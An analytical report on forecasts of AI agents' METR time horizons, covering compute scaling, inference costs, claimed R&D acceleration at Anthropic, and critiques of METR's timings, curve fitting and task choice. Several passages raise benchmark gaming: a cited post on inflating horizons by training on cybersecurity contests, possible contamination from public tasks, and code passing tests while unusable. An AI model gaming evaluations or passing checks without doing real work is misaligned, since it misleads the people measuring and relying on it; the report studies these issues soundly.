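The power law in this model comes partly from the trend it is meant to explain. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and within the model that is possible only if γ is constant. As a separate check, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay almost the same. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The team inferred most of these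 horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so with fixed algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. Better algorithms account for much of the remaining growth in horizons. At OpenAI, horizons and total research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

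Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening within the model families is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late rather than two.

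The time horizons of OpenAI's agents and their competitors have since grown faster than the trend behind this forecast. At the current pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month in 2027, before the projected slowdown. The 80% milestone is further away, so it is more exposed to the slowdown. The more fundamental weakness is that the model treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. Adding human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up the research without more chips.

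### What longer tasks cost

Developers might also be lengthening horizons by using more inference compute on every task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether an agent's "hourly" cost was rising, meaning the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the human time for that task. If task costs and horizons both tripled, the hourly cost would not change, and agents would be as cheap relative to people as before.

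Ord read the costs off a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with the budget per task. At their most economical, agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities, with o3 reaching $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half and GPT-5 reaching $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord found moderate evidence of an exponential rise. He warned that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models were probably too high.

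A later analysis of METR's individual runs, with more and newer models, found instead that successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this share did not grow as horizons lengthened. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for the longest successful tasks by the length of a much shorter task. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas a horizon of that length on Ord's chart required a budget of more than $10.

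The run records are the better evidence, because they show what agents spent on particular tasks. They leave out most of the cost of failure, and an agent may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Still, rising inference costs do not seem to have driven the trend. The exponentially growing costs in the logarithmic view are mostly for training and research, and METR's chart does not include them.

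### Is the steady line bending?

If returns to compute are logarithmic and effective compute grows exponentially at a constant rate, capability should rise linearly over time. Researchers often look for this linear trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score with no natural unit. The trend may no longer be linear, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models.

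Lewis doubts these are independent confirmations. In 2024, benchmark makers turned to mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as models appeared that were especially good at them. Around the same time, the best models moved from the very short tasks in METR's suite to the longer ones, which may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Either change could make a trend line steeper even if progress had not sped up.

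More recent evidence comes from METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The result concerns well-specified tasks, so AP (2026) put it too broadly in reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

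Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's time horizons also do not clearly show the same change. If their logarithm moved in step with the ECI, progress 1.4 times as fast across all developers would have cut the doubling time to between two and three months, but the figure reported in November was roughly 3.6 months. This comparison is rough because the task suites and periods differ.

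Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. If so, returns to compute could still be logarithmic while yearly gains grow, because each unit of compute now achieves more. This would also weaken the assumption behind the seven-year delay, since a chip shortage would slow progress less if AI systems were finding better ways to use chips.

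## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

The arguments about compute rely on METR's horizons, but critics have questioned nearly every step in producing them. If an error makes every horizon twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same, and a forecast based on a seven-month doubling is off by only seven months. An error that grows from one AI model to the next does change the doubling time. A horizon could also be accurate for METR's tasks but a poor guide to performance on other work.

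### Human timings

The human times for long tasks are the weakest data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, and Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the whole suite as relying on an expert's figure instead of valid timings. A co-author of the original paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people and had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

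In METR's March 2026 research note, Barry estimated how noisy the task times are. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too long, just as the top scorers on an exam are likely to have been a bit lucky. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

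Barry corrected for the noise by adding more of it, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. If it is about right, horizons also grew more slowly than the uncorrected figures suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of roughly an hour, so the doubling time between the two models rises from a little over three months to about four.

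ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, 2026, examines other weaknesses in the human timings. METR's fit treats each human time as exact, even if it comes from one or two attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

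A systematic error would distort the level of the horizons more. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That is about eight months of progress at the long-run pace and four at the pace reported in November. Stronger people may also have worked on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time but that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

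The testers were also new to the work, so METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in practice. If familiarity saves the same share of time on every task, using experienced employees' times would lower the horizons but not change their growth rate. If it saves a larger share on long tasks, the horizons would also grow more slowly.

### Fitting the curve

METR's fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with methods from standardized testing, which assign a difficulty to each question and an ability to each student. They used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. They found that difficulty hardly rises between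 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily below and above that range. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line on all 12 measures tested. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some models the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

Equal multiples of the horizon are therefore not equal steps in ability. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their fitting does not use release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. Their ability scores, suitably rescaled, also match METR's original estimates almost exactly. This fits Lewis's suggestion that the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability than the horizon itself. Among longer tasks, there might be other ranges where difficulty barely rises with length or rises steeply. The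 horizon would then jump or stall as models reached them, even if the models were improving steadily.

METR's choices in fitting the curve most affect its estimates for the newest models, which have the fewest hard tasks to constrain them. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty term that had made its curves too shallow, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tried about ten other reasonable methods. These lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, though the results generally stayed within the published intervals. Estimates for older models changed less, so METR's standard fit may slightly exaggerate recent growth.

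Moss's 80% horizons are roughly a tenth as long as METR's, but using them would push forecast dates back by no more than about a year, because they lower the whole trend line without changing its slope.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers, and finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference could come from how the new horizon is defined. Success rates fall with task length for both people and models, and the horizon is the point where the two curves cross. When their slopes are similar, a small shift in one curve moves that point a long way. If the slope b is 0.6 for the model and 0.43 for people, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing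 point by 3.5 doublings. The result also depends on the human success rates, which combine results from people of different ability.

### A handful of tasks

Barry considers the choice of tasks, which often accounts for a factor of two in either direction, a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had complained that just 14 tasks dominated the year's debate about AI, and that a developer could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests. A commenter on the post cited METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from under two hours to more than 20, as a sign that the data were too sparse for reliable conclusions.

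A later result shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate. About 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public, and when Barry left them out, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, where Opus 4.5 failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. Leaving out the public tasks and also correcting for noisy timings lowers the horizon to 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is barely inside the published interval.

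METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling its own tasks, so they account for chance in which tasks ended up in the suite, but not for whether the suite as a whole favors the skills developers train for. If developers put increasing effort into such skills, horizons would grow faster on METR's tasks than on others. The 14 tasks did not create the trend, because growth stayed fast when METR enlarged the suite and again when it moved to TH2. But METR chose the newer tasks for their relevance to AI research, which developers also prioritize.

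### A flattening curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. By their fit, growth stopped accelerating on June 6, 2025, and will now slow down. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison unfairly favors the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimizes errors in the logarithm, so that missing by a factor of two counts the same for a one-minute horizon as for a two-hour one.

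The ceiling of such a curve is twice its height on the date when growth stops accelerating. METR's original figures were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the ceiling would be somewhere between three and five hours. METR first measured Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and after a correction in March put its horizon at about 12 hours. Even the low end of its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May, and the models in November's update reached about 40 hours.

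A second model in the paper multiplies two S-curves. One represents the underlying language model, and the other represents reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves can look exponential until the last one flattens. Their forecast stays close to METR's original trend until early July 2026 and then levels off. On that trend, which doubles every seven months, the horizon would have been only five or six hours in July. The reasoning curve is halfway to its ceiling in June, so it can at most double the horizon after that. This forecast is also far below the 40 hours reported in November.

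Ge and colleagues offered their models as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and they correctly argued that past data cannot rule out a plateau. Growth in time horizons might still stop without another advance as large as reasoning. The 2026 results rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but not a much higher one.

### Work that a program can't score

METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real work, and Transformer points out that the first is automatic scoring. In follow-up research, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole. For example, code that passes every test may still be too badly organized for anyone to build on.

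This lowers the horizon for real work, and it could also slow its growth. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. However, Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved about as fast on their messier tasks as on the others, although programs also scored those messier tasks.

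In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that on video-understanding tasks, the time people need is only weakly related to whether AI succeeds. Another team found the same on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If an agent is nearly as likely to succeed on long tasks as on short ones, a small improvement can lengthen its time horizon enormously.

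METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings can't be turned into a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

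### Staff tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do work assigned by their own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these data contradict METR's trend. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and these were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

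METR did not measure those longer horizons. They depend on the relation between ECI and time horizon continuing to hold for the newest models, and the ratios also depend on which models one compares. The ratios rose to 133 and 177 when Naam used 26.7 hours, an estimate for the best model available on September 1. METR's direct measurements suggest a smaller gap. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's figure.

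Some staff requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Impossible tasks greatly affect an 80% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with b = 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a third of its length. If 17.5% are impossible, the horizon shrinks about 32-fold, which would explain almost the whole gap at OpenAI. At 20%, it falls to zero. The 50% horizon would only halve with 17.5% impossible, so comparing 50% horizons would be much fairer.

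OpenAI and METR may also be measuring different people's time. If OpenAI's figure is the time its own staff would need, 12 minutes could correspond to between 1 and 3.6 hours for METR's outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code. Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be far ahead of both OpenAI and Google, but that doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with estimates for the same models.

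Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks or a constant difference between staff and contractors would shorten every horizon by about the same factor, so neither explains the slow growth. But the record covers only four months at one company, and employees may give agents harder work as the models improve. To tell whether the models are improving more slowly than the trend or the tasks are getting harder, OpenAI would have to run each new model on the same staff tasks.
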